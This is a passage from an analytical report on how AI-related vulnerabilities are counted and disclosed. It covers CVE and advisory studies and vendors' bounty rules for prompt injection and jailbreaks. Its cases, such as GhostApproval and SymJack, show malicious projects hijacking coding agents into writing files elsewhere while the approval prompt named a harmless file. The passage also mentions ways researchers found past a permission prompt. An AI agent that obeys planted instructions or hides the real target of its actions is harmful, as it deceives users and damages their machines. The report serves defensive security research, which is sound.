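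Two of the researchers then labelled 100 advisories, drawn at random from the first two groups in the table, using OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. An advisory could have several labels. The two researchers agreed well before discussing their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (this measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The most common labels were supply chain (44 advisories), excessive agency (20) and prompt injection (18).

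This second labelling adds the route an attacker takes to the faulty code. An advisory for spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software, cites only code injection. That label correctly identifies what a developer should repair, but it doesn't show that the exploit ran through prompt templates and model-generated content.

The OWASP labels also give a rough count of combined exploits. Of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection, ten were also labelled as mishandled model output and ten as excessive agency, with seven having both of these labels. So in 13 of the 18, the labels indicate a manipulated model together with software that trusted it too much or gave it too much power.

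The 44 supply-chain labels are less informative because OWASP's category covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, and almost any flaw in an open-source package is a supply-chain risk to the people who install it. Shifat and colleagues interpret the large number as a sign that exposure is concentrated in surrounding components "rather than in model internals alone". But the advisories in their sample concern packages from software registries such as PyPI and npm. A model that customers rent over the internet isn't a package in a registry, so it could hardly have appeared as the affected product.

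### Exploits that need a model

Ma and colleagues asked more narrowly what goes wrong when an exploit cannot work without the model. Only 41 of their 2,888 vulnerabilities qualified, and they left out any with insufficient evidence. They counted 11 such vulnerabilities in an earlier dataset of 1,229 from the supply chain of AI applications.

They grouped the 41 by what the surrounding software did with the model's output.

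| What the software did | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Ran the output as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 |
| Let the model choose privileged tools or what to pass to them | 7 |
| Displayed it without making it safe | 4 |
| Parsed it or passed it on unsafely | 3 |

Every group describes a mistake in software because Ma and colleagues classified the 41 cases by where the output caused damage, not by why the model produced it. If they had sorted the same cases by how the attacker influenced the model, the table would have looked like a list of model failures.

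The records for about two-thirds of the 41 vulnerabilities list some form of injection. The other 75 vulnerabilities in software built around language models were a more ordinary mix, with more path traversal, cross-site scripting and exhaustion of computing resources. The 41 were more severe than other software flaws, although the paper's abstract and main text give different figures for the gap. The components came from Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and bounty hunters have an incentive to look for serious flaws.

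### Where developers made the repairs

Ma and colleagues found the developers' published patch for each of the 116 vulnerabilities. Patches for the 41 vulnerabilities that needed a model were longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the rest, but the typical patch in both groups changed a single file. The researchers examined each changed section and concluded that the repairs for the 41 were all at boundaries that exist because a model is involved.

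CVE-2024-12911 affected LlamaIndex, a framework that let a model write database queries. A malicious query could create files on the host machine. The developers fixed this with a SQLite feature that lets a program forbid particular actions. The model could still write a dangerous query, but the database would block it. In ChuanhuChatGPT, the chatbot interface with the cross-site scripting flaw CVE-2024-3402, the developers restored a cleaning step just before messages appeared on screen, so that it applied to all of them.

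Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI could write such patches. They paired five repair programs with four models and counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every test attack and kept the product's normal functions working. On average, the 20 pairings repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model and about 36.6% of the 75 that did not. Unsafe display flaws were the hardest to repair, and 15 of the 20 pairings fixed none of them.

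The failures help explain why it matters where a repair is made. For LlamaIndex, one repair program wrote a filter that rejected any query containing certain words, and so blocked harmless queries too. For ChuanhuChatGPT, a program cleaned messages on one path through the code but missed another. Both repairs were meant to catch bad output early, while the human developers put the control where the output took effect.

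It is less certain that flaws involving a model are inherently harder for AI to repair. The most successful pairing fixed 22 of the 41 flaws that needed a model (54%) and 56% of the other 75. Across all pairings, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for flaws that needed a model. After the researchers adjusted for all their other factors together, including programming language and severity, the figure rose to 0.78. They give no margin of error for that estimate, but if it were as wide as those for their simpler estimates, it would include no difference.

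The developers' patches are more useful for assigning fault, because they bear on whether software can use a model securely, which is the question in CVE rule 4.2.14. The software in these 41 cases appears able to do so, at least for the attacks and functions the researchers tested, because changing only the software stopped the attacks.

But the study could not have produced many counterexamples. Its repair tests required a patched version of the software, which excluded any exploit that no software change could prevent. The maintainers of an open-source framework also can't retrain another company's model, so they would have patched the framework even if they considered the model defective. The researchers replayed predetermined malicious outputs instead of running a live model, which made the tests repeatable but left untested whether a more resistant model would have prevented the attack.

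### Sorting the whole CVE list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, asked whether the CVE Program was ready to capture AI vulnerabilities. He took about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and had a system of AI agents classify them, with one part of the system criticising the other's answers. The system put about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, in one of two AI categories:

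- AI supply chain, meaning traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI (1.05% of all records, or about 1,340)
- adversarial AI, meaning direct attacks on AI of the kinds listed by NIST, the US standards institute (0.52%, or about 670)

Adversarial AI made up about a third of the AI-related records. Maugeri found that these disclosures became more frequent from 2024, but that some types of attack on NIST's list were still underrepresented.

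The abstract doesn't report the classifier's accuracy, which matters when a category is this rare. If the classifier had wrongly labelled 1% of the unrelated records as AI, that would have produced about 1,260 false positives, nearly two-thirds of the total it reported. It could also have missed real cases. The figures are better used as a guide to rough proportions than as a count.

Maugeri recommends adding fuller sources, such as the complete advisories, to the CVE records. This would especially help with combined exploits. If the record for the help-desk leak included only the file tool's missing path check, a classifier would probably file it under the supply chain or miss the connection with AI, even though the attack depended on a manipulated model.

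In all three studies, ordinary software flaws make up most of the AI-related records, but there is no common figure for how often a model is involved. Ma and colleagues' 41 cases are 35% of the vulnerabilities they tied to language-model software, but only 1.4% of everything they collected. The 13 advisories in GitHub's sample are 13% of a group that the researchers already filtered for a connection with language models. Maugeri's adversarial category isn't limited to language models and doesn't correspond to either of these.

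### How many AI vulnerabilities are there?

Definitions affect the total even more. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues from the security company Trend Micro, counted 6,086 AI vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025, using a keyword search followed by a check with a language model. Just over half concerned graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. A flaw in a graphics driver matters to companies that run AI on the hardware, but an attacker may be able to exploit it on a computer that has never run a language model.

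| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues, 2018–2025 | CVE records affecting AI systems, including hardware | 6,086 |
| Girnus and colleagues, 2018–2025 | The part concerning language-model tools and applications | 1,243 |
| Maugeri, 2021–2025 | CVE records related to AI | About 2,000 |
| Shifat and colleagues, January 2025–January 2026 | GitHub advisories mentioning language-model terms | 295 |
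| Ma and colleagues, 2023–2025 | Flaws in selected open-source software that need a language model | 41 |
| CWE, to mid-November 2026 | Records citing CWE-1427, the prompting weakness | 29 |

Different periods explain only part of the gap between the two studies' shares. Girnus and colleagues' yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 5,513 AI vulnerabilities, or 3.3% of all CVE records, about twice Maugeri's share. Maugeri presented his study in October 2025, so it lacks the end of a year with an unusually large number of AI records. But even without 2025, Girnus and colleagues' share is 2.8%.

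Their ranking of weaknesses looks much like the one from GitHub's advisories, with cross-site scripting, code injection and unsafe deserialization at the top. However, only 664 records, about 11% of their dataset, had a CWE label, so labeling the rest could change the order.

The 29 records under CWE-1427, the prompting weakness, are a particularly poor measure of prompt injection. If the hand-labelled sample of GitHub advisories was representative, that database alone gained about 47 prompt injection advisories in 13 months. CWE-1427 is still new, and analysts often instead cite the weakness that the injected instructions exploited. The number of records under CWE-1427 is also changing quickly, having risen from 19 to 29 in a month.

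In 11 of these records, published between August and November 2026, the affected product is always an application, an agent framework or a tool, so the label also doesn't mean that someone has blamed a model. One of them, CVE-2026-114107, concerns Vibe-Trading, an agent that could run an attacker's commands with full control of the machine. The record cites only the prompting weakness, but according to its description, the software had neither a list of permitted commands nor an approval step. Another, for the editor Lavish (CVE-2026-102344), cites three ordinary weaknesses in addition to the prompting one, and part of the harm can occur without a model.

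### Why the counts can't clear the models

These records would look much the same if models were often at fault, so they are weak evidence that models are rarely at fault.

Suppose a panel of experts studied 100 combined exploits in 100 different products and decided that the model was the worse component in 80 of them. Suppose also that the CNAs that handled the original reports could not tell whether the model could be used securely, so they followed rule 4.2.14 and assigned IDs to the products that used it. The database would then contain 100 records that name software and none that names a model. It would contain the same 100 records if the panel had blamed the model in only five cases, so a reader could not tell from the records alone how often the model was the worse component.

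Real CNAs are less uniform than this. The rules allow them to name a model, and some might do so in clear cases. If they named the model in one of every 50 cases where it was at fault, 80 such cases would produce one or two records. The lack of records naming models is therefore slight evidence that clear cases are uncommon. That evidence is even weaker if CNAs accept NVIDIA's argument that IDs should be assigned to frameworks and applications, because they would then almost never name a model, whatever the facts.

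Cases in which a model is at fault can also fail to reach a CNA. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for receiving reports, and that policies were less consistent about accepting reports of flaws in models. Researchers then miss more cases when they search databases of software packages or match the names of open-source components. These choices are reasonable for studying software, but together they leave few opportunities to find a defective model.

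The number of records is also an unreliable measure of the number of defects. If 20 suppliers each forget the same check, they get 20 IDs, but a bad update that makes one model easier to manipulate in all 20 products would normally get at most one. Software would dominate the totals even if CNAs assigned fault perfectly, because there are many more applications than models.

The studies are still useful despite the selection problem. In 75 of the cases that Ma and colleagues traced, an attacker did not need the model, so a more resistant one would not have helped. The exploits themselves support that conclusion, regardless of which product the record named. The patches for the other 41 show that developers can often prevent serious harm without waiting for better models. But the ratio of 75 to 41 applies to published flaws in selected open-source software, and there is no good reason to expect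 the same ratio in hosted assistants.

Direct tests avoid much of this problem because researchers choose the model in advance. In the Gray Swan competition described earlier, attackers hijacked agents built on every one of the 13 models, a weakness that the CVE records barely reflect. But these hijackings don't show that the model was the component most in need of repair. To find out, researchers would have to run the same attacks on the same software with several models, and then on the same model with different software controls. Reporters could supply some of this evidence if CVE records had fields for whether the exploit needs a model, which models the reporter tried, and which of them followed the attacker's instructions.

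## Which reports do AI companies accept as vulnerabilities?

Whether a flaw reaches a vulnerability database depends partly on which reports companies accept. Companies state which reports they accept in their disclosure policies and in the rules of their bug bounty programs, which pay researchers for valid reports.

### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is a later version of the study cited above. It covers 264 companies that build products with substantial AI in them, drawn from nine product categories compiled by the market research firm Gartner. Piao, Li and Woods looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, then sorted every passage about AI by what it accepted or excluded.

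Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) have no reporting channel, not even a contact address for security reports. Only 48 (18%) address AI explicitly, which is 29% of the 168 companies that have some channel. A few of these 48, such as Tripadvisor, mention their AI systems only to exclude them from the reports they accept.

The percentages for particular flaws are shares of the times a policy mentioned the flaw, not of companies, so they have a much smaller base.

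| Flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share of mentions | Share of all 264 companies, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model or its weights) | 10 | 9 | 90% | 3.4% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1.1% |

Most AI companies have not stated a position on prompt injections, so it would be wrong to say that 71% of them accept prompt injections as vulnerabilities. About 44% of the 264 companies take security reports under policies that never mention AI, and some of these companies accept prompt injections in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has such a policy but has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection.

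Companies were most consistent when they defined a flaw by its effect, such as one customer reading another's data. They accepted 29 of 32 such mentions (91%). This supports Thacker's advice to name the unauthorised action in a report's title. A researcher is more likely to get the same exploit accepted by reporting that the help desk sends confidential files to strangers than by reporting a prompt injection.

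About half of model suppliers mention AI in their policies, but far fewer of the other companies do. This is a problem for combined exploits, because the missing check is usually in an application or tool. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward reports to their model supplier or disclose which AI services they use, so researchers can find the right policy.

They also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database and 260 academic papers. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain because the database depends heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly fixed.

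The papers suggest that policies lagged behind research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first companies to explicitly accept reports of such attacks. The delay was shorter for prompt injection. The study dates the software company Asana's policy, the first to cover prompt injection, to 2020, but this is hard to believe because the term only came into use in 2022. A company may also have accepted a type of report for years before adding it to a policy.

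### OpenAI's three routes

OpenAI has separate rules for CVE IDs, security rewards and safety rewards. OpenAI (2025) published the rules for CVE IDs on 20 November. As a CVE Numbering Authority, it assigns IDs for flaws that outsiders report in its own products. It excludes problems with model "behavior or content", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs those reports to other channels. The policy does not mention prompt injection.

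Even a flaw that passes this test may not get an ID. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. It never assigns them for misconfigurations or for defence-in-depth fixes, which add a second layer of protection behind an existing one. OpenAI could classify a new confirmation step in an agent framework as defence in depth.

A flaw in a model that customers use over the internet may therefore never get a CVE record, which is another reason why few CVE records name a model. If the help desk rented its model from OpenAI, OpenAI might classify the response to the ticket as model behaviour. If OpenAI instead accepted that the response was a security flaw, it would probably correct the model on its own servers and publish no record. However, the policy does not necessarily decide the outcome, because a supervising organisation can intervene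 once a flaw is public.

The Safety Bug Bounty is more receptive. OpenAI created it for problems that pose a real risk without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts a prompt injection on these conditions:

- a third party's text takes over a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser or ChatGPT Agent
- the agent performs a harmful action or leaks the user's sensitive information
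- the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time

Researchers who test connections made through MCP, a standard for linking models to tools, must also follow the terms of any third party involved. Other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents can qualify if the report shows plausible and material harm.

The 50% threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it is a poor measure of danger. A planted ticket that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet an outsider who submitted it 22 times would have about a 90% chance of causing at least one leak, if the attempts were independent.

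The threshold is a particular problem for combined exploits. The help desk's file tool opens a forbidden file whenever it receives a request for one, but an attack through the model works only when the model makes that request. A researcher who demonstrates the whole attack could miss the threshold because of the model's inconsistency, even though the tool's defect is reproducible every time. It would be safer to test the tool directly and report the missing check to a security programme.

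### How Microsoft, Google and Anthropic draw the line

Microsoft comes closest to judging a combined exploit as a whole. Its severity classification for AI systems lists prompt injection as a type of vulnerability and rates it by its effect on other users. Prompt injection is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to do something first. The help-desk leak would probably be Important, because an employee asked the assistant to deal with the ticket. If the assistant opened tickets automatically, the same two defects would be Critical.

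In Microsoft's example of a prompt injection, a model wrongly gives untrusted text priority over the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The model makes the mistake, but the rating depends on what the whole product let the attacker do. Microsoft can therefore rate the report before anyone decides which component was more at fault.

Microsoft doesn't regard extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, but VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to OpsTree REMS for revealing its system prompt. Organisations can therefore disagree about whether the same outcome is a vulnerability even when only one product is involved.

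Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers third-party and open-source components in its consumer assistant, but Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. The program excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker. The maximum award is normally $8,000 for the category that includes prompt injection and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits both gets the higher award, so researchers have a financial reason to trace an exploit to an ordinary software flaw.

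In December 2025, Microsoft extended its rewards to any critical flaw that directly affects its online services, regardless of who owns the code. Its reason, given in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), was that vulnerabilities often emerge "at the seams where components interact". This policy works well for exploits that combine flaws in several components, provided the damage occurs in a Microsoft service, but less well for assistants that customers build themselves. For a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft excluded flaws in insecurely designed agents that users had created, which left the builders responsible for those agents.

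Google used to handle AI reports in a programme for abuse. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections against exploitation at scale. A missing path check is clearly a loophole, but a model's tendency to follow instructions is closer to a feature, since the product would be useless without it.

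In October 2025, Google launched a separate AI programme with a single table of rewards for abuse and security problems. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, although Google still wants people to report them. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Google paid for a finding in which injected text could make one of its agents reveal secrets. The most likely explanation is that Google excludes manipulating a model's output alone but may pay for what an attacker achieves with it.

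Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 cover vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. They exclude "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, and provide a separate email address for reporting those issues. Like OpenAI's CVE policy, the rules don't mention prompt injection, so a researcher has to guess whether a hijacked agent counts as a problem with the code or with the model's responses.

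Researchers should submit one vulnerability per report unless they need to chain several to demonstrate the impact, so a single report can cover a combined exploit. However, Anthropic may pay only $100 if it coordinates a repair that a third party carries out. A researcher who showed that Claude could trigger the flaw in the help desk's file tool might earn only that amount, because the tool's author would write the fix.

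Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that accepts edits automatically, and other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. The CVE rules treat changed default settings similarly.

### Where the help-desk report would go

Which reports a company accepts depends on whether it supplied only the model or the whole assistant. Both cases assume that the researcher reports the complete leak.

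| Company | It supplied only the model | It supplied the whole assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety team, with a reward only at its discretion; a CVE ID is unlikely | Security Bug Bounty for the missing check; Safety Bug Bounty for the hijack if it works at least half the time |
| Google | Probably out of scope for a reward, though Google invites the report | AI reward programme, preferably described as a data leak |
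| Microsoft | Security portal, but likely to be treated as a flaw in the customer's agent | Security portal, probably rated Important |
| Anthropic | Unclear, with the address for model safety as the fallback | Public bug bounty, as a vulnerability in code |

The second column is less certain than the third because these companies wrote their rules mainly for their own products. OpenAI's examples of hijacked agents, for instance, are all agents it runs. A flaw in an assistant that a customer built on OpenAI's model could qualify only under a general clause, which says OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". For the help desk, that step is a path check, which OpenAI can't add to somebody else's tool.

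A report about a complete product is unlikely to be neglected if it includes an obvious defect in the code, such as a missing check, because the security team can fix that without judging the model. Neglect is more likely when every check works, as when a planted ticket gets the assistant to send a stranger another customer's record from a folder it is allowed to read. The security team might conclude that the model misbehaved and that the safety team should handle it. The safety team might reply that the model produced no prohibited content, or that the attack works only a third of the time.

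The researcher would have a good argument under most of these rules, since the stranger obtained data that he had no right to see. But the researcher might have to make that argument twice. OpenAI reduces this risk by letting its safety and security teams pass reports to each other, "depending on scope and ownership". Microsoft takes both safety and security reports through one portal, where researchers label content problems as "AI derived harm". Anthropic's bounty rules give separate addresses for the two kinds and don't say whether reports can be passed between them. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists another address for jailbreaks and similar concerns.

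Nobody knows how often reports go astray in this way. Piao and colleagues suggest that future research examine which departments receive reports sent to the alternative addresses. Their deliberately provocative guess is that software engineers get the traditional bugs and data scientists get the AI ones. If that is right, fixing a combined exploit would take both groups.

Transferring a report within a company also doesn't help when the model and the tool come from different suppliers. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party until it confirms in writing that they may, but leaves them free to report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. Both rules are hard to apply to a combined exploit, because the tool's author is a third party who needs to know about the flaw to fix it.

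### The companies' reasons

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned problems that researchers can't reliably reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

Lack of impact is the strongest reason to reject a report, but it rules out very few exploits that span a model and its surrounding software. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session", but the help-desk leak harmed other people.

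A company that pays for flaws has to confirm that they exist, which is difficult because a model may refuse a request that it previously fulfilled. An earlier Anthropic bounty for jailbreaks accepted only repeatable flaws that could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). A company could instead ask for a success rate over a stated number of attempts and pay more for higher rates, which would preserve useful information that a single cut-off discards.

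Companies have good reason not to pay for each new wording of an attack when they can't fix each one separately. Anthropic had a similar problem in ordinary code when researchers kept finding ways past the permission prompt in Claude Code. It began work on a broader fix and warned that it would probably close further reports as duplicates. Microsoft doesn't normally reward reports of a type of flaw if it is already investigating broad mitigations for that type. These policies make financial sense for the companies, but researchers can't tell from outside whether their finding is really a duplicate, and the product remains exposed until the broader fix arrives.

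The volume of reports has become a more pressing concern, though it was not among the reasons Piao and colleagues counted. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that a surge of AI-assisted reports had overwhelmed some organisations and that the Internet Bug Bounty had temporarily stopped accepting new ones. Because the surge concerns software flaws of every kind, it justifies stricter standards of proof for all reports, but not the exclusion of flaws that involve a model. Anthropic's rules take the more defensible course of requiring a working demonstration and letting the company close theoretical reports written by AI.

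### Do scope rules discourage reports?

Researchers object that unclear or narrow rules make them less likely to report what they find. They may spend days on an exploit, only to learn that it is ineligible. They may also fear legal action, since testing somebody else's product can break its terms of service. Piao and colleagues cite earlier work that criticised AI companies for relying on secrecy and failing to protect outside researchers. They also describe how Boucher and Anderson tried to alert several companies to a flaw in how models read specially encoded text. The two received little response, and most model providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

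Two Google security managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, and Google (2026) later said that its separate AI programme had improved clarity. Clearer rules can still discourage reports, because a researcher who reads that prompt injections are out of scope may not realise that Google could pay for a report of one that steals data.

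Policies that mention AI are otherwise more helpful than those that don't. Two-thirds include a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, compared with 18% of the rest. Companies also don't usually pay less for AI flaws than for traditional ones. Of 33 bounty programmes with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for both, nine paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. These figures may partly reflect the size and experience of the companies that have updated their policies, so adding a paragraph about AI would not by itself improve a small company's programme.

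None of this measures how often researchers decide not to report a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues studied policies rather than researchers, and recommend interviewing bug hunters next. It is plausible that some researchers don't report what they find, especially combined exploits, because they have to choose which component to blame before they know which programme will pay. Rewards alone are also a poor measure of openness. The Next Web found that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub all paid for reports of hijacked agents without publishing an advisory or assigning a CVE ID, so users of older versions had no public warning.

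## What happens when several companies receive the same report?

A company's disclosure policy does not always predict how it will handle a borderline report. Several times in 2025 and 2026, researchers found the same flaw in multiple coding assistants (agents that read and change a programmer's files) and reported it to every supplier. The companies had nearly the same evidence, but their responses ranged from a critical CVE record to a refusal the next day.

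### GhostApproval

The best-documented case is *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026 by Wiz, a cloud security company that is now part of Google. In all six assistants Wiz tested, a malicious project could lead the assistant to change a file elsewhere on the user's computer, while any approval request named only a harmless-looking file inside the project. This was a combined exploit because it required the model to follow planted instructions and the software to fail to detect which file would actually be changed.

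| Company and product | Date of report | Decision by 8 July | CVE ID | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Q Developer) | 5 March | Accepted | CVE-2026-12958 | 27 May |
| Cursor | 27 February | Accepted | CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0, 2 April |
| Google (Antigravity) | 26 February | Accepted | Undecided | 22 May |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged only | None | None |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | 2 March | Acknowledged only, on 23 June | None | None |
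| Anthropic (Claude Code) | 14 February | Refused on 15 February | None | Disputed |

Wiz gives 5 June as the date of Cursor's repair. But *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), a report by the security company Cato Networks on a flaw with the same CVE ID, says Cursor released version 3.0 on 2 April. Both sources say this version contains the repair.

The flaw was worse in some products than in others. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked the user before making the change but gave the wrong location. Amazon Q and Windsurf made the change and then offered to undo it, and Augment did not ask at all. The two companies with no repair at publication were among the three whose users could not refuse the change beforehand.

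Wiz writes that the majority of suppliers treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six did. A company could most plausibly blame the user if its product asked the user first. Three of the products did, and two of their suppliers fixed the flaw.

According to Wiz, the model's written reasoning in several products identified the real destination, but the approval request left it out. Wiz prints the same sentence as evidence for both Claude Code and Augment, so one attribution may be a mistake. If the general observation is right, a model that was better at detecting the danger would not have been enough. The software also had to show the user what the model had found or check the destination itself, although a more cautious model could have stopped on its own.

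The two CVE IDs cover only part of Wiz's complaint. The AWS bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), describes a missing check on where a file name leads. MITRE's CVE record for Cursor, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), describes a check that could fail and let the assistant write without approval. Neither mentions an approval request that names the wrong file, which Wiz considered the more serious half of the problem. Cursor and Amazon accepted that their software handled files badly, but their records set no precedent on whether a misleading approval request is itself a vulnerability.

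### Why Anthropic refused

Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust the folder before a session starts, and later asks them to approve the particular edit. Anthropic told Wiz that an attack in which the user gives both approvals "falls outside our current threat model", and closed the report as "informative", a label for reports that a company doesn't treat as vulnerabilities.

The first half of this argument has some force. A coding assistant is often expected to run the project it is working on, so someone who trusts a malicious project may be harmed even if the assistant works perfectly, and no supplier can promise to prevent that.

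The second half is weaker. Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information, and a user who approves a change to one file has not approved a change to another. The mismatch also looks like a breach of an implicit security policy under the CVE definition, since most users would surely expect the file named in the request to be the one that changes.

Anthropic later defended a broader position when a researcher reported that the Claude Code extension for the VS Code editor still showed misleading locations. It closed that report as informative too. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports Anthropic's reply that the approval request is itself a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displays are not part of the security control. On that view, the request is a sufficient safeguard even when it names the wrong file. But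 users have little besides those details to base their decision on.

The researcher asked why Claude Code requests approval at all if trusting a folder covers everything in it. The researcher also pointed out that trust can go out of date, because an attacker who steals a colleague's account could add something malicious to a shared project long after everyone has trusted it. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a February 2026 report about how trust persists in this way in three coding agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed the report without a fix.

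Amazon, by contrast, assigned a CVE ID to a flaw that it says attackers can exploit only if the user has trusted a malicious project. The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, could let the project run commands automatically. Amazon lists it in the same bulletin as its GhostApproval repair.

Anthropic has accepted several other flaws involving malicious projects or misleading file locations. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe working closely with Anthropic's security team on flaws that let a project run commands and steal access keys. GitLab (2026) lists a flaw that let Claude Code versions before 2.1.7 get around a rule the user had set, and MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) records another that let versions before 2.1.64 write outside the project without asking. But the security company Adversa AI says in *SymJack* (2026) that Anthropic rejected its report, which was similar to Wiz's.

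| Flaw in Claude Code | What the user had agreed to | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A project could start programs before the user had trusted it (CVE-2025-59536) | Nothing yet | Accepted |
| A file link got around a rule against access (CVE-2026-25724) | The user had forbidden it | Accepted |
| Claude Code could write outside the project (CVE-2026-39861) | Nothing | Accepted |
| GhostApproval | A change to a different file | Refused |
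| SymJack | A copy to a different location | Refused |
| VS Code extension | A change to a different file | Refused |

These decisions are fairly consistent. Anthropic accepted flaws in which Claude Code acted without permission or against the user's instructions, and refused those in which the user gave permission based on a misleading description. I think many users would still consider this the wrong place to draw the line if they saw the two halves of the table together.

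### Did Anthropic repair the flaw anyway?

Press reports disagree about when Claude Code began warning users. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says that Anthropic added a warning around the time Wiz revealed its findings. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* reports that Anthropic said its protections came before Wiz's report.

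Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that an internal review had led it to add the warning for edits and writes, which shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. ITPro's account gives no date. There is no good evidence that Anthropic added the first warning in response to Wiz.

The warning may not have worked in the case that Wiz reported. Wiz's summary lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, which is later than 2.1.32. If Wiz tested that version, the warning either failed to appear or did not make the real destination clear. Wiz confirms only that versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify the destination and warn users before writing to a sensitive file.

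Adversa AI found missing warnings in version 2.1.128 and a partial improvement in 2.1.129. Its report was about files copied by a typed command, which triggers a different approval request, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's date. Anthropic most likely started adding warnings before either company reported the problem and extended them over several months.

The refused report about Claude Code has no CVE ID, although some coverage of GhostApproval gives it one. Callahan's *GhostApproval* (2026), for example, gives CVE-2026-39861, but the MITRE record for that ID describes the flaw in which Claude Code wrote outside the project without requesting approval. Wiz's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-39861*, credits a different researcher, and Wiz's GhostApproval summary lists no ID for Anthropic.

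Augment took a firmer position after publication. According to *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, Augment told the trade outlet SC Media that the behaviour was expected and that it would not issue a patch, and Windsurf had still not shipped a fix. Augment's refusal is harder to defend than Anthropic's because Augment's users had not approved the change.

Amazon's fix reaches most customers through automatic updates, while Cursor and Google users need a version that includes the fix. Claude Code's command-line version now shows the real destination, but 송 reported in November that version 2.1.322 of its VS Code extension, which has more than 30 million installations, still did not.

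### When one company gives two answers

Adversa AI sent its report to six companies in spring 2026. The flaw again let a malicious project disguise where a file would go, this time when the user approved copying it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI declined the report, and Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report. xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa AI published its findings in late May.

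Google described the attack as users harming themselves and treated their explicit approval as intended behaviour. Yet days earlier, it had fixed Antigravity in response to Wiz's report, even though users had also approved the change in that attack. Adversa AI's report covered Google's command-line tools and relied on a copying command rather than the assistant's editing function. That may explain Google's different responses, but the objection about uninformed consent applies equally to both reports. Google's ownership of Wiz might have helped Wiz's report get attention, but the published accounts don't show that it did.

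Cursor reversed its decision on one set of reports. On 19 February, Cato Networks reported two flaws that let an attacker's text lead Cursor's agent to write files outside its permitted area without the user's approval. Cursor rejected the reports four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor said its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data, even when the server was standard and harmless.

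Cato then wrote directly to Cursor's security team to stress how severe the flaws were. The team reopened the reports on 26 February. Version 3.0 fixed both flaws, which received separate CVE IDs in June. Wiz reported its related finding the day after Cato wrote to the team. That may have added to the pressure, but Cursor had already changed its position.

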